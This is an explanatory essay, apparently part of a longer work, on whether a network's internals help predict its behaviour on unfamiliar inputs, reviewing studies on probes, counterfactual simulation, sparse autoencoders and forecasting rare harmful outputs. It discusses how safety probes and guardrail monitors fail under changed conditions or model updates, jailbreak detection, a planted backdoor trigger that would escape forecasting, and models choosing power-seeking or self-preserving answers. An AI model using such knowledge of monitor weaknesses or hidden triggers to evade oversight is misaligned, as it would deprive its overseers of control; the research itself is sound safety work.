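Several research groups have tested whether a network's internals help predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Some try to predict which rule the network will follow, and others whether a particular answer will be wrong. A safety case depends more on predicting how often the network will fail in service, and the best-developed forecasts of that do not use its internals.

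### Which rule a network will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either correctly nested, as in (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore score perfectly either by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest. The two rules give different results for strings such as ))((, which never appeared in training.

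The networks had one to three layers and differed in their training settings, starting weights and order of examples. All of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the differences that appeared on 1,000 strings of the new kind. About a quarter of the networks accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and about a tenth rejected at least 90 percent of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified each new string by its first bracket, a shortcut that would have caused many errors on familiar strings.

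To predict which networks would follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues examined attention, the weights that set how strongly each position in the input affects the computation at another. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these weights in parallel. In some networks, a head's weights at the end of a string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Such a head tracks whether the brackets nest, so Li and colleagues predicted that a network with one would follow the rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed it. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

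They also tested several predictors on networks left out of the fitting. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
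| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when the fitted data included networks with the same settings, and using them requires no interpretability. They were almost useless for unfamiliar settings, while the internal patterns kept some of their predictive value. Examining the networks' internals therefore helped where a fitted correlation had to extrapolate, although only six groups of settings contained enough variety to test this.

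The evidence on whether the nesting heads caused the behaviour they predicted is mixed. Li and colleagues ablated the attention by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more, so those heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. This test sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, which is what the prediction uses, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

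In the same test, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but substantially changed behaviour on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablated a component and tested only familiar inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that the component did not matter.

Li and colleagues repeated the work with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a network has to move "does" to the front, but a network that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't". A head that picked out the main verb's auxiliary predicted whether a network followed the correct rule with an AUROC of 0.76, and ablating it changed the behaviour by less than one percentage point. Predictions using the head were right 72 percent of the time, a modest gain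 over the 67 percent from always predicting the correct rule, which the reported figures imply about 53 of the 79 networks followed.

In both tasks, the researchers knew the possible rules beforehand and could train many networks to compare. The developer of a large language model usually has neither advantage.

### Whether an answer is wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) mainly studied one larger network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took tasks the network usually gets right, changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

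One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that a model can solve these by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the part of the network's activity that holds this variable. For each new sentence, they copied that part into several other sentences that the network had completed correctly. If the variable means "first", the network should now complete each of those sentences with its own first name. The score is the share of the k copies that behave as the mechanism implies:

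score = (number of outputs that match) / k

A high score suggests that the network is using its usual mechanism on the new sentence, so its answer is probably correct. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which would help in predicting rare failures.

They compared it with the network's confidence (the probability the network assigns to its own answer) and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for five of the ten changes they tested. The confidence column gives the best result from several versions of that measure, and the probe uses activity at the last position in the prompt.

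| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with a name | Different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Checking a price range | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

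Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. It helped most with names and prices, where researchers know the mechanism well. For the exam, which mixes subjects such as law and algebra, they know little beyond the shared multiple-choice format, and the gain was small. With longer prompts in the instruction task, plain confidence was better.

Part of the improvement came from moving the probe to the part of the network that holds the relevant variable, which raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81 for names and from 0.63 to 0.69 for prices. The rest came from the simulation, which requires running the network many times for each answer.

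These scores overstate how useful the method would be as an alarm, because half of the answers in each test set were wrong, whereas the network was right 91 percent of the time with the currency changed. An AUROC of 0.86 is roughly enough to catch 80 percent of wrong answers while flagging 25 percent of correct ones. In 1,000 answers, the method would catch 72 of the 90 errors and raise about 230 false alarms.

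### Whether prediction requires the cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable predictors are features that help cause the answer, whereas Li and colleagues show that a pattern can predict without being a cause. Most of the apparent conflict arises because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues judge a single answer by checking whether the usual mechanism is working on that input, so they have to know the mechanism. Li and colleagues compare whole networks, so they can use any pattern that reliably accompanies a rule.

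A representation can have a strong causal effect on a network's output without being a good predictor of whether that output is correct. Huang and colleagues found some representations like this in early layers, probably because the network computes them equally well whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

Researchers still disagree about how far a pattern that is not a cause can be trusted when conditions change. Such a pattern may disappear in networks trained differently, just as a correlation between corrosion and a convenient measurement may disappear in another plant. Li and colleagues found that their patterns still held, though more weakly, when the settings changed. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence against a strong form of the caution drawn from corrosion, because a mechanism found on familiar inputs improved predictions on unfamiliar ones, though nobody has run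 both teams' methods on the same networks.

### More realistic tasks

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, a system in which a language model takes a series of actions to complete a task. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to browse live websites. At each step it received a list of the actions available on the page, and in about a third of 2,071 steps it chose an action not on the list. A probe that read the network's activity before it wrote anything predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then shifted the network's activity along a direction found with a similar probe, at the point where the network begins to name a page element. This corrected 85 percent of the errors but turned 7 percent of the valid actions into errors, which would reduce the error rate from 33 to about 10 percent.

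They were much worse at explaining the errors than at predicting them. Adjusting the components that seemed most involved fixed at most 8.9 percent of the errors. The agent's source of information also varied. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. In corrosion, by contrast, engineers can usually explain a failure better than they can predict it.

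Both the probe and the correction also became much less effective when the researchers gave the agent the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON (a common data format). A developer would not need either for this error, since a short program can check whether an action is on the list. The experiment is more useful as a test of interpretability on a realistic task, but it covers only one fairly small model and one kind of failure.

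*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that could provide a broader test. Entrants would receive an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and would have to predict whether the model will still succeed after changes to the problem, such as different numbers. The plan includes 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight leading models from an earlier mathematics competition.

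So far the organisers have reported only preliminary baselines for one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The stated uncertainties, 7.5 and 10 points, are too large to rank the two reliably. The hidden test will use new problems, but the public data will include every type of model used in the test. Good results would therefore not show whether a method works on a new type of model.

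### Probes under changing conditions

Probes take little compute to run, so developers can use them to monitor very large models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's main family of language models, reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list poor performance when the data change as a general limitation of mechanistic methods.

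Other recent results are mixed. In *Legible Failures* (2026), models had to track which obligation belongs to which entity in a text. Across six models, a probe fitted once and then left unchanged beat the models' own confidence by 0.10 on average under three kinds of change, but for one model it did worse than confidence in at least one condition. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe fitted on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. Describing the network's activity relative to a fixed set of reference inputs raised this to 0.75, but did not help with screening for harmful content.

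*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) comes closer to forecasting. While a model is still reasoning, its probes estimate the probability that the model will later behave in a certain way. They indicate fairly accurately where the reasoning is heading, though their estimates do not match the actual probabilities exactly. Each forecast covers one response already in progress, so a developer could not use it to predict how many future responses will go wrong.

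Updating a model can also spoil a probe without affecting its AUROC. Suppose a probe blocks any request that scores above 0.8, and an update raises every score by 0.1. The ranking of requests, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but the probe now blocks harmless requests that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that checking the ranking misses most of these harmful updates, while measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless requests detects most of them. It is therefore safest to measure that rate again after each update, just as it is safest to test each new batch of an alloy.

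The clearest negative result concerns sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that the features would correspond to concepts people can understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* describes how they tested the method on unfamiliar inputs, in this case new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Probes restricted to a few understandable features did worse than ordinary linear probes, although they should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

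*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that combining sparse autoencoders with simpler methods gave no consistent improvement over the simpler methods alone. The two results show that a more understandable description of a network can be a worse basis for predicting its behaviour. They don't show that internals are useless for prediction, because the linear probes that performed better also use the network's activity.

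### How often a network will fail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures from a network's outputs alone. Its method is closely related to the Gumbel method for estimating the depth of the deepest pit, with queries in place of small areas of metal and the most dangerous query in place of the deepest pit.

An ordinary test records only whether a query produced a harmful output. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability p that it would, either from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or by sampling many answers to the same query. A query that produces harmful output once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass a single test, but its p is still useful information. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the most dangerous of n queries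 grows roughly as

ψ(n) = A + B ln n

They fit A and B to the ten highest test scores, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The line then predicts a p of about 1.7 percent for the most dangerous query in 100,000. A user who sent that query 60 times would get one harmful answer on average, although no query in the test had a p close to 1.7 percent. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs, and if the second value were half as large, the prediction would fall to 0.6 percent.

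Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 queries per substance and forecast the results for 10,000 or more. The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, much as EPRI fitted one to all its welds. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

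| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error of 1.7, which is a factor of 50, because 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method underestimated the highest p 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal. The log-normal probably did worse because ordinary queries determine most of its shape, while the risk comes from the extreme ones.

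Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of the model giving any useful instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest p would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of assigned roles that would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal.

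The method assumes that the test queries and the future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt their queries and users may put a model to new uses. Their forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has tested whether it does.

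The forecast also requires the danger to increase gradually towards the worst queries, so that the ten highest scores in the test give some sign of how dangerous worse queries would be. A planted trigger, such as the year 2024 in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, might produce no such increase, and the line would then predict safety. Knowledge of the mechanism could reveal that the network responds to the year, but the developer would still have to estimate how often users will mention 2024.

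Developers can try to make the test queries more like real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes this approach by simulating a model's use before release. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive. Each update would shorten the extrapolation, as each inspection does for a cracked weld, but an attacker could still introduce a new kind of query between updates.
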